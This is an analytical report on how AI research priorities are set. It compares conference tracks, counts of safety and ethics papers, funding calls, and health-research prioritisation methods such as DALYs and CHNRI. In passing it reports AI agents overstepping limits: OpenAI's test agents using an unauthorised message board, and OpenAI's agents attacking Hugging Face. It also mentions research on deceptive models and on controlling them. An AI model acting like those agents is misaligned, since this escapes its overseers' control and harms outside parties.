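The same scale gives the lowest mark to problems with limited immediate potential for social impact. A study of how to control AI systems that don't exist yet would score poorly on that criterion, however important the subject. It has a better chance in the alignment track, where reviewers don't score how soon anyone could use the work.

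Neither special track has a separate score for the harm a paper could cause. One of the two social-impact papers that won awards in 2026 presented a way to detect slums in satellite images. A city could use the method to decide where to lay water pipes, or to plan evictions. Reviewers may well consider such harm, but the scoring doesn't require them to.

### Submissions and acceptances

AAAI received 30,948 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before (AAAI, 2026). Nearly 29,000 were for the main track, according to the introduction to AAAI's proceedings. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 22,977 submissions went on to full review. The main track accepted about 17.5%, or roughly 4,000 papers if AAAI calculated the rate from the submissions that received full review.

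That leaves about 2,000 submissions for the special tracks and any other parts of the programme counted in the total. AAAI's summary gives no separate figure for either track, so their acceptance rates are uncertain. AAAI's alignment volume lists 106 papers. If the alignment track was as selective as the main track, it received about 600 submissions.

Papers in the alignment track took up 586 pages of the AAAI proceedings in 2025 and about 980 in 2026, an increase of roughly two-thirds, while submissions to the whole conference doubled. Social-impact papers filled one issue and part of another in 2026, compared with a single issue for alignment, which suggests that AAAI accepted more social-impact papers.

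The 106 alignment papers cover a wide range of subjects. Some closely fit the future-risks framing, including a test of language models' ability to deceive and two studies of how people can supervise AI systems. Another, on bias against 93 stigmatised groups, fits the immediate-harms framing. The track also includes a benchmark for Chinese essay writing, a study of colour perception in AI models and a system for diagnosing skin cancer, so counting the whole track as research on loss of control would overestimate the amount of that research.

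### Does a separate track let everyone else stop caring?

Conference organisers can choose suitable reviewers for a special track and tell them what to look for. If a team spent two years testing whether a simple flood forecast helps farmers, a main-track reviewer might reject the paper because the algorithm is old, but social-impact reviewers would count the field trial and its effect on practice in the paper's favour. A special track also gives young researchers some assurance that a major conference wants work on their subject, and it can have its own prizes. In 2026, AAAI gave two outstanding-paper awards specifically to social-impact papers.

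A separate track may lead researchers and reviewers in the main track to see safety and social effects as someone else's job. Because the main track is so large, even a small change there could cancel the gain. If one in 40 of its roughly 4,000 accepted papers left out a useful safety test because alignment now had its own track, about 100 papers would be worse, nearly as many as the alignment track published. FAccT goes further in dividing the research because it is a separate conference.

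AAAI has kept some of these subjects in the main track. It still lists ethics as a topic in its call and welcomes papers that criticise the field's goals and assumptions, and the 2026 proceedings include a main-track section on philosophy and ethics. But responsible research practice is only an "additional consideration" for reviewers. AAAI's instructions for 2027 make ethical statements optional, and any statement has to fit within the seven pages of content. It is plausible that main-track authors paid less attention to harm after the alignment track opened, but nobody appears to have tested this.

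Authors also have to choose a track themselves, because AAAI does not transfer papers between the main track and the two special ones. A study of bias in medical software could suit any of the three, and a wrong choice might get it rejected. Some authors may also relabel ordinary work to suit a track. The instructions exempt both special tracks from the limit of ten submissions per author, although the main call states the limit without an exception, so a prolific researcher has a reason to describe an eleventh paper as alignment. Authors could not use the alignment track as a second chance after a main-track rejection, because its deadline was 21 August and the first rejections came on 24 September.

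NeurIPS compromises by having main-track authors choose a contribution type, such as "Theory" or "Use-Inspired", and giving reviewers guidelines on how to interpret the criteria for that type. The flood study could then get a fair reading in the main track. It would still need reviewers who understand field trials, and they may be hard to find when there are tens of thousands of submissions to review.

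The best arrangement would probably combine required statements with specialist tracks. Publishing 106 alignment papers cannot make thousands of other authors careful, but every author can answer a few questions about harm, which takes little effort and catches some obvious problems. Because a paragraph at the end of a paper on faster training cannot replace a study of how models deceive their supervisors, specialist tracks can support research that needs years of work and expert judgement.

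### One award, two kinds of benefit

AAAI also gives a $25,000 prize for AI that benefits humanity. It set up the award in 2019 with Squirrel Ai Learning, an education company that funds it, and first presented it in 2021. AAAI's *AI for Humanity Award* describes the purpose as recognising AI's positive effects in protecting, enhancing and improving human life.

In 2024 the prize went to Milind Tambe for applying AI to public safety, conservation and public health. In 2025 it went to Stuart Russell for his theoretical work on beneficial AI and his leadership in creating the field of AI safety. Russell had signed the 2015 open letter and helped write the research agenda behind it. Tambe's work had helped people and wildlife directly, whereas much of the value of Russell's work depends on whether it helps prevent future harm.

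AAAI advises nominators to wait if a project has had only limited impact. This advice suits a deployed health programme better than research meant to prevent a disaster, because there may be little impact to measure if the disaster is prevented. Russell could still qualify because he had influenced other researchers, but a young scientist with a promising but untested safety method would have more trouble. The 2026 prize went to Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind for helping communities around the world shape how AI is used, so Russell remains the only one of the six winners honoured for AI safety.

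## What the major conferences published, and what is missing

Ten leading AI conferences accepted 20,160 main-track papers in 2025, too many for anyone to read, so researchers who study the field now sort papers with language models. To count safety and ethics papers in detail, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 for *Whose Safety?* About 76% came from four machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS and AAAI, 21% from three conferences on language processing, and only 2.5% from three on ethics, including FAccT.

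Silva and Oduro, who are critics of AI safety, argue that the field treats threats to humanity in general as catastrophes but treats harm to Black people as mere bias. They said in advance which results would contradict them, and their counts are useful even to people who reject the argument.

### How the sorting worked

They gave a language model the title and abstract of each paper and had it choose one of four classes:

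- AI ethics, meaning research on harms that AI causes to people and groups
- AI safety, meaning research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems
- reliability and explanation of narrower systems
- everything else

The researchers told the model to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers but not add them. The first stage produced 8,374 candidates. In the second, a related model with longer instructions scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper, and the researchers dropped those where it was a side issue. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

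To check the results, they had a model from a different family repeat both stages on samples. The two models agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper and 85% of second-stage decisions. Cohen's kappa for the second stage was only 0.46, because two models that approve most papers will often agree by chance.

One of the researchers then judged the cases where the two models disagreed. She agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 second-stage cases but in only 12 of 30 first-stage cases, and all 18 first-stage errors were papers the model should have dropped. This check could not catch papers that both models misclassified. The totals are reliable enough to show large trends, but not differences of a few dozen papers.

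### Safety's growth and its narrow lead

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when there were 160. The number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 (6.0%) over the same period.

Safety led ethics by only 69 papers in 2025, and moving 35 papers from safety to ethics would reverse that lead. Without the three ethics conferences, safety's lead is clearer, at 1,255 papers to 836. The growth is far too large for sorting errors to explain.

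The share of ethics papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. It would probably have fallen if safety had drawn many researchers away from ethics, as the distraction argument claims. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, the share was 4.2% in 2025, close to its six-year average of 4.1%. Ethics might still have grown faster if safety had been less popular.

### What each field studies most and least

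Three subjects make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as people intend). Ethics is lopsided too. The table gives the three largest subjects in each field and some of the smallest:

| Safety subject | Papers | Ethics subject | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
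| Interpretability | 761 | Privacy | 949 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | Fair allocation of jobs, loans and the like | 883 |
| Alignment training | 398 | Stereotypes and social bias | 690 |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | Labour and data work | 58 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | Global South and decolonial perspectives | 42 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | Environmental and societal impact | 33 |
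| Control of untrustworthy models | 2 | Surveillance and policing | 27 |
| Biological risks | 1 | AI in the public sector | 25 |

People who put present harms first often name discrimination, surveillance and job loss together, but only discrimination gets much attention at these conferences. Some of the gap comes from classifying each paper under one main subject, so a study of racial bias in police face recognition may count as fairness instead of surveillance. Economists also publish research on job loss in their own journals.

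About 5% of ethics papers use evidence from deployed systems, and 10% use data from human participants. Among safety papers, each figure is about 1%, and 94% rely on automated scores. Studies like the one of the hospital software that passed over Black patients are therefore rare in both fields, probably because few researchers get access to deployed systems.

Of the safety papers, 246 (11%) mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. However, Silva and Oduro did not count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people, so their count could exclude an abstract about preventing human extinction. Their figure supports the narrower criticism that safety researchers seldom write about particular groups whom an existing system might hurt.

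Only eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This is partly because most research on social bias counts as ethics under the sorting rules. Silva and Oduro therefore checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found only three that describe racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others show that filters for toxic language, which developers use to make models safer, work badly for speakers of African American English. These papers present this as an ethics problem, so people designing future filters could easily miss it.

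### Are there really only 28 papers on catastrophe?

Silva and Oduro conclude that research on catastrophic risk is almost absent from the conferences. They count 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risks, which is 1.3% of safety research.

That leaves out a lot of work with the same purpose. For example, 113 papers deal with "scalable oversight", which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check themselves. Researchers study it largely because they fear losing control of such systems. The total depends on which neighbouring subjects one adds:

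| Subjects counted as work on catastrophic risk | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 28 | 1% |
| Adding oversight, monitoring, outside audits, and models made to misbehave for study | 175 | 8% |
| Adding multi-agent safety and the theory of agents | 231 | 11% |
| Adding red-teaming and safeguards | 777 | 36% |
| Adding interpretability | 1,538 | 70% |

The last two rows count too much work as safety. A red-teamer may be trying to make a chatbot insult someone, and the sorting rules include general interpretability work even when it studies a toy model. About 10% seems a more defensible estimate than 1% or 70%.

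Much of this research also appears elsewhere. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests for dangerous capabilities probably appear. They presumably left out AAAI's alignment track too, since they collected only main-track papers. The investigations of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face were published as reports, not conference papers.

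So the figure of 28 is a poor measure of how much research people do on catastrophic risk. But it suggests that a student who reads only papers from the main conferences will rarely come across research on controlling an untrustworthy model, and that much of this research does not go through conference peer review.

### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship among AI safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords, then a language model, to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. Among the 4,564 people with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people in the same field.

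The figures for the separate fields are lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a tie between the fields counts against both. Together, the three percentages imply that of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, about half the ties would be between the fields.

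The divide is real, but less sharp than the 83.1% figure suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both fields in their papers. The published percentages are consistent only if the calculation omits these people or assigns them to one side, yet they are the people most likely to connect the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile, because 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. This is weaker evidence, because the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the field labels at random. A few prolific authors connect the whole network, whatever their field. The two groups are also not especially far apart. Five steps or fewer connect 17% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 24% of pairs within safety and 15% within ethics.

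### Whether the papers discuss each other's concerns

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the contents of 3,555 papers, because people can learn from a field without writing papers with its members. The ethics papers came from two conferences, FAccT and AIES. The safety papers included both peer-reviewed papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because new safety work often appears first as a preprint or blog post.

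A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it addressed the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 combined concerns from both fields without really discussing the fields' disagreements, 59 worked on a shared problem, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. The shared problem was often whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack.

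A paper counted as "disengaged" may still mention the other field, as a quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers do at least once. Many papers have no reason to do more. A paper on a faster way to map a model's internal features, for example, need not discuss hiring discrimination. It is hard to say whether 95.4% is unusual without the same measurement for another pair of neighbouring fields.

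The scores are also debatable. Agreement in the human check was weak at first, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent test.

### Why the counts of safety differ

The three studies give very different impressions of the two fields' sizes:

| Study | Safety papers | Ethics papers | What counts as safety |
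|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 | 4,226 | Research on highly capable systems |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,874 | 2,959 | Also robustness and explainability in general |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 1,780 | 1,775 | Papers from selected safety sources |

A method that helps a car's camera recognise road signs in fog would probably count as safety research for Roytburg and Miller. Silva and Oduro would call it reliability research, because the camera system is narrow and the danger is an ordinary error. Roytburg and Miller left another 609 papers in a mixed group.

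Silva and Oduro tested how much this matters by matching 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. Of the papers classed as safety in the earlier study, Silva and Oduro had classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as neither safety, ethics nor reliability. The classifications matched for 81% of ethics papers. With the broader definition, safety might have overtaken ethics in a different year. The near-equal totals in the third study don't measure the size of each field, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose their sources to represent each field.

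Silva and Oduro also split privacy research between "ethics" and "safety." They count methods for training a model without exposing private data as ethics, but attacks that extract such data from a language model as safety. Privacy accounts for almost half the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, so readers who take ethics to mean research on discrimination will overestimate how much of that research the two conferences publish.

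### Benefits need a separate count

None of these studies measures research on AI's benefits. Silva and Oduro put scientific applications under "everything else", and Roytburg and Miller excluded papers that merely apply AI to another field. A program that forecasts floods for farmers would appear in neither count, so we can't tell from the 6.4% for safety whether risks get too much attention compared with benefits.

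The best evidence on benefits comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label 47,078 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, with up to nine subjects such as healthcare and education. Research on AI harms and on inclusion grew fastest, while poverty, peacebuilding and environmental protection remained little studied.

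Their labels were loose enough that 77% of papers received at least one. *Beyond Good Intentions* (Adauto, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used the United Nations' development goals instead and classed only about 13% of the archive as research for social good. It too found that poverty and climate were hardly addressed. *How Good Is NLP?* (Jin and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of one 2020 conference, found little on extreme poverty, hunger, clean water or clean energy. Language software may not be able to help much with some of these problems, but three studies with different methods all found little on poverty, so the gap is probably real.

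A review that Karamolegkou and colleagues cite found only 20 NLP papers on socio-economic status. Another review found 22 papers that use AI to detect poverty, and just one used language. Many other researchers in this area work with satellite images, so poverty is less neglected in AI as a whole than in NLP. Lack of data is a large part of the difficulty. People rarely reveal their income in text, so researchers rely on substitutes such as education, and most existing datasets aren't public. A shared, carefully anonymised dataset would be a good project for a funder of public goods.

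Hate speech is well studied but early warning of wars is not, so the amount of peacebuilding research depends on whether work on hate speech counts. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assigns 26% of social-good papers in the archive to the UN goal on peace, probably because that includes research on hate speech. Karamolegkou and colleagues put online harms in a separate category and reserve peacebuilding for work such as predicting conflicts and monitoring human rights.

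Conference counts also miss most useful applications. LeFevre and colleagues examined 309,208 papers and found that most social-good work appeared outside NLP conferences and was written by people who seldom publish at them. Even regular authors at those conferences were about three times as likely to address a social problem when they published elsewhere. In journals and conferences outside the field, health made up 47% of social-good papers and education 25%. These figures are approximate because the search included papers on machine learning in general, and one of the study's examples concerns medical images. Still, a funder who looked only at NLP conferences would greatly underestimate research on health.

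### A $10 million call for a subject with 19 papers

Multi-agent safety concerns what happens when AI systems interact. Two companies' sales agents might each behave well when tested alone, yet learn to keep prices high when they interact. Silva and Oduro found 19 papers on such risks in six years, but the ten conferences they covered did not include AAMAS, which is devoted to multi-agent systems.

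In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org, offered up to $10 million for multi-agent AI safety research (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). They asked for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, secure ways for agents to identify and trust each other, and methods for overseeing populations of agents.

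The Cooperative AI Foundation's full call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, covers future risks and applies a public-goods test. Under "philanthropic fit", reviewers ask whether a clear market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This resembles the Laude Institute's test for self-driving cars, but reviewers apply it to every proposal. Companies can join projects but can't lead them.

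Grants run for one or two years and go up to $1 million, so the money would cover ten of the largest projects or 33 of $300,000. Even ten teams could soon publish more than 19 papers. The call concentrates on agents from different organisations. The 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board during OpenAI's tests all belonged to one company, so that incident shows why groups of agents matter but isn't quite what the funders have in mind.

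### Did funders cause the pattern?

Whether funding caused the growth in safety papers can't be determined from the counts, because none of the researchers recorded who paid for each paper and several other things changed at the same time. Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT gave researchers a powerful new kind of system to study and companies began hiring more people to study it. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals came in 2025, too late to explain that rise, though its earlier grants may have helped.

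A shortage of papers can also lead to funding. Funders offered money for multi-agent safety partly because so little research existed. Someone who later saw a large budget and few papers might wrongly conclude that the money had failed. Similarly, the 2025 call marked tests of AI control as a favourite, while the conferences published two papers on control in six years. That could mean grants rarely lead to conference papers, the results will take longer, or the staff deliberately chose a neglected subject.

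A subject may have few accepted papers because few were submitted or because reviewers rejected them. Conferences would need to publish the subjects of rejected papers before anyone could tell which. Jin and colleagues state that funding agencies have a large influence on NLP research. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A proper test would compare the later papers of equally good applicants who won and lost grants, as Myers did in biomedicine.

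### What each framing leaves thin

The table lists subjects that get little attention in these counts, though supporters of each framing have reason to want them studied. The last two rows cover work that falls between AI safety and AI ethics.

| Framing | Thin subject | Evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Poverty | 20 NLP papers on socio-economic status in one review | Other researchers use satellite images |
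| Public goods | Predicting conflict and monitoring human rights | Among the subjects Karamolegkou and colleagues call underexplored | Some counts of "peace" include hate speech |
| Public goods | Climate and environment | Thin in two surveys of the ACL Anthology | Much applied work appears in other fields' journals |
| Immediate harms | Surveillance and policing | 27 of 4,226 ethics papers | Some face-recognition studies count as fairness |
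| Immediate harms | Work and jobs | 58 of 4,226 ethics papers | Economists publish elsewhere |
| Immediate harms | Evidence from systems in use | About 5% of ethics papers | Judged from abstracts only |
| Future risks | Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risks | 28 of 2,182 safety papers | About 230 with closely related subjects, and more in preprints |
| Future risks | Interacting AI agents | 19 of 2,182 safety papers | The specialist conference is missing |
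| Between immediate harms and future risks | Racial harm treated as a safety problem | 3 of 254 papers focused on race | Judged from abstracts only |
| Between immediate harms and future risks | Shared problems of safety and ethics | 59 of about 3,500 papers | Many papers have no reason to combine the two |

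## Health research: ranking by disease burden, expert scores and patients' choices

A funder can't work out which subject deserves more money by counting conference papers, because nobody knows how much research each subject needs. Health funders have faced the same difficulty for decades. Some compare spending with the harm each disease does, some have experts score possible projects, and others ask patients and the people who treat them.

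### Counting lost years of healthy life

Deaths alone are a poor measure of harm, since some diseases, such as depression, directly kill few people but disable many. Health researchers therefore use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. To count DALYs, they add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disease, weighted by how disabling it is. Suppose a woman with a life expectancy of 80 falls ill at 40 and dies at 60. If each year of illness counts as a quarter of a healthy year lost, she loses 5 years to disability and 20 to early death, or 25 DALYs.

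In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on 29 conditions with several measures of disease burden. DALYs predicted spending best but explained only 39% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.6.

In 1998, a review that Congress had requested recommended giving burden more weight. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the comparison for 2006 and found no improvement, with DALYs explaining 33% of the variation. On average, a condition with twice the burden of another received only 37% more money. The table shows the three conditions whose funding was furthest above what their burden predicted, and the three furthest below:

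| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 ($ million) | DALYs lost in North America, 2004 | Difference from predicted funding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 2,902 | 583,000 | +2,474 |
| Diabetes | 1,038 | 1,473,000 | +390 |
| Conditions around birth | 789 | 793,000 | +297 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 67 | 1,647,000 | −613 |
| Injuries | 355 | 4,484,000 | −691 |
| Depression | 335 | 4,564,000 | −719 |

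The NIH spent about $5,000 on AIDS research for each disability-adjusted life year (DALY) lost to AIDS, and $73 on depression research for each one lost to depression. It also tended to spend more on diseases whose charities raised more money, which may reflect lobbying or simply public concern.

How bad the mismatch looks depends on the method. Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which keep one very large item such as AIDS from dominating the result. *The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) used plain percentages for years between 1994 and 2019. DALYs explained an average of 13% of the variation without AIDS, and almost none with it. But *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds Across Diseases* (Sampat and Buterbaugh) found that funding was strongly related to deaths and hospital stays. The NIH therefore does not seem to ignore burden, though its spending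 on AIDS and depression is far from proportional to it.

Politicians can also change the pattern quickly. In 2016 Congress increased funding for Alzheimer's research by an amount equal to about 5% of the NIH budget, although the disease's share of the burden had not changed. Carter and Gevorkian report that some researchers then mentioned Alzheimer's in barely related grants. Open Philanthropy similarly suspected some AI researchers of relabelling their work after 2015.

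*Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) matched 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with 16 groups of diseases. Cancer, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had a larger share of the papers than of the global disease burden, while heart and circulatory diseases, respiratory infections, and conditions of mothers and newborns had a smaller share.

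They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a correlation. It is zero when every disease has the same share of research as of burden, and rises as the shares move apart. The usual formula multiplies each disease's research share by the logarithm of the ratio of its research share to its burden share, then adds up the results. If two diseases each cause half the burden but one gets 80% of the papers, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

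The global divergence between research and disease burden halved between 1999 and 2019, mainly because the burden of infectious diseases fell closer to the small share of research they received. When the researchers recalculated the divergence with every disease's share of papers fixed at its 1999 level, they got almost the same decline. Scientists kept studying much the same diseases until COVID-19, when respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% of disease research in 2019 to 12–14% in the next two years.

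### Why burden can mislead even in health

Research on a disease can at most eliminate the disease's burden. The economist Frank Lichtenberg calls this the potential benefit of the research and distinguishes it from the actual benefit, which depends on scientific opportunity, meaning whether anyone has a promising idea. If a disease causes 1,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to be lost each year and the best available project would cut that by 0.5%, the project would prevent the loss of 5 DALYs a year. A project that cut the much smaller burden of another disease from 200 DALYs a year to 180 would prevent the loss of 20, four times as many.

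Discoveries about one disease can help with others. Carter and Gevorkian point out that HIV drugs led to similar treatments for hepatitis C, a benefit that isn't counted in the DALYs for AIDS. The burden of AIDS is low in America partly because earlier research produced good treatments, so a low burden today doesn't show that the research was a mistake.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has defended a "fair-share principle", under which each disease would receive research money in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving tractability aside. Wang (2026) objects in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* that the principle ignores how suffering is distributed. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.4% of the world's disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. The principle would give the two groups nearly equal funding,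 although a typical malaria patient loses far more than someone with back pain.

Wang also objects that burden estimates assign harm to diseases and their immediate causes. A funder who follows them will tend to pay for drugs and laboratory work, and may overlook research on social conditions that contribute to many diseases. She still thinks the principle would be a useful starting point for discussion if the estimates included those conditions, since diseases of poor people receive so little research.

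### AI has no equivalent of the DALY

Silva and Oduro's counts of AI papers show how much research each subject receives. Comparing that research with the burden of harm would also require a common unit for a patient who misses out on extra nursing, a tenant under surveillance and a worker who loses a job. Researchers could invent such a unit, but they would lack good data for measuring harms with it. Health researchers can start from death certificates and disease surveys, whereas many people rejected by a biased program never learn why.

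Partial measures are possible. Obermeyer's team counted the untreated illness that a hospital's software missed, and a similar study could count benefits that were wrongly refused. Such figures can help a funder choose between two audits of medical software, but not between an audit and a study of AI's effect on wages.

The lack of case counts is a bigger problem for future risks. A disaster that has never happened has a recorded burden of zero, and any other figure depends mostly on a guess at its probability. Health has a milder version of this problem. COVID-19, for example, had caused no DALYs before it appeared.

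A funder can estimate the value of an AI tool for treating malaria from the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) lost to the disease, but has no such figure for a test for deceptive AI. A funder who insisted on DALYs would therefore favour medical benefits over AI risks simply because the benefits are easier to measure.

### Scoring research before it happens

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed a method that compares possible projects instead of diseases, and includes scientific opportunity. Rudan, Gibson and colleagues (2008), in *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments*, describe it in 15 steps, which come down to these:

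1. Managers acting for the funders specify whose health they want to improve, where, by when and at what level of risk.
2. They choose criteria. The standard five are whether a study can answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether it could reach people, how much of the burden it could remove, and whether it would reduce inequality.
3. Experts list the competing projects.
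4. Working separately, experts answer three yes-or-no questions about each project for each criterion. "Yes" earns 1 point and "no" earns 0. Experts who know the subject but can't decide give half a point, and those who don't know enough leave a blank.
5. The managers divide the points by the number of answers, ignoring blanks.
6. People with a stake in the research, such as patients or taxpayers, set a minimum score for each criterion and divide $100 among the criteria to show how much each one matters.
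7. The managers drop projects that miss a minimum and rank the others by their weighted average.

For example, four experts have room for 12 answers on one criterion. If they give eight yeses, one half, one no and two blanks, the project scores 8.5 out of 10, or 85%. The table compares two invented projects on childhood pneumonia, using three criteria:

| | Weight ($) | Train health workers to spot it earlier | Develop a new vaccine |
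|---|---|---|---|
| Can a study answer the question? | 20 | 85% | 60% |
| Could the result reach people? | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| How much of the burden could it remove? | 60 | 45% | 85% |
| **Simple average** | | **70%** | **65%** |
| **Weighted average** | | **60%** | **73%** |

Training ranks first on a simple average. The vaccine ranks first if the weights strongly favour reducing disease burden, but a minimum score of 55% for reaching people would eliminate it. Outsiders can therefore change the result without judging the science. However, in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed the first 50 uses of the method and found that only 13 had involved outside stakeholders.

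Igor Rudan, who led the method's development, calls the scores a measure of "collective optimism", so a score of 85% doesn't mean an 85% chance of success. If every expert thinks a study is slightly more likely to succeed than fail, they may all answer yes, and it will score 100%. Averages can also hide a fatal weakness. A project whose question no study could answer would still average 67% in the table if it scored perfectly on the other two criteria, which is a good reason to set a minimum score for each criterion.

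The deadline affects the ranking too. Most of the 50 exercises looked for results within ten years, and experts often favored research on delivering existing treatments over research on new ones. Rudan and colleagues think a deadline of 20 or 30 years would have moved basic science up the list.

*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) reports that rankings become stable once about 45–55 knowledgeable people have scored the projects. Another group of similar experts would therefore probably produce a similar list. This doesn't show that the list is right, because averaging more scores doesn't remove a bias the whole field shares. The experts also usually suggest the projects they later score, so they have an interest in the outcome.

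Funders also often disagreed with researchers in 2009, when 16 representatives of funding organisations judged the top research priorities for preventing child deaths. Rudan (2016) says the method gives funders information but doesn't tell them where to invest.

### Fifty-three experts on 105 areas of AI research

The nearest AI equivalent is a survey about technical research on reliability and security. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas, and 53 took part, about 10%. The experts chose the categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5:

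- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. The top five areas were:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Experts per rating |
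|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what new abilities models gain as they grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

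Coefficient Giving also considers importance and tractability, along with neglectedness, but the fixed sum makes tractability much more concrete because an expert has to judge what a plausible grant would achieve. The fixed sum also puts expensive or slow work at a disadvantage. Controlling access to AI models scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security problems need larger programmes over more years. A low tractability score is therefore a reason not to make a small grant, but not necessarily to avoid the subject.

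The exact ranking is not very reliable. If one of the four experts who rated the top area's tractability had scored it two points lower, the area would have dropped to fifth place. No area had more than 16 raters, far below the 45–55 at which CHNRI rankings become stable, and 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. The broad pattern is more reliable. Tests for dangerous abilities scored well in several categories, and theoretical work on how models learn scored badly. Monitoring AI agents, which had nine raters, also looks like a good choice in hindsight, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face more than a year after the survey closed.

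The larger problem is that O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had written important papers in the areas on the list, then encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a strong signal to funders, but specialists in almost any field might say that $10 million would help it. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own work. CHNRI's experts have a similar conflict of interest, but they all receive the same list and score their rivals' ideas as well as their own.

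The definition of importance also settles much of the dispute between framings in advance. Biased hiring software is unlikely to kill 100 people, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out research on governance and social factors. Their results can help a funder who has already decided to work on severe risks, but can't show that severe risks should come before discrimination.

### What AI researchers in general think

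A wider sample reduces the problem of self-interest. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (10%) replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently take a risk seriously and think that others exaggerate it, but these answers are little help to a funder deciding how much to spend.

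Only 17% of these researchers agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, so most did not see it as a serious obstacle to AI's benefits.

Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated differed greatly between professions, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. A funder could therefore get very different advice depending on whom it consults. The safety researchers' average is very rough, because the sample included only about ten of them and most came from a fellowship in which Field also took part.

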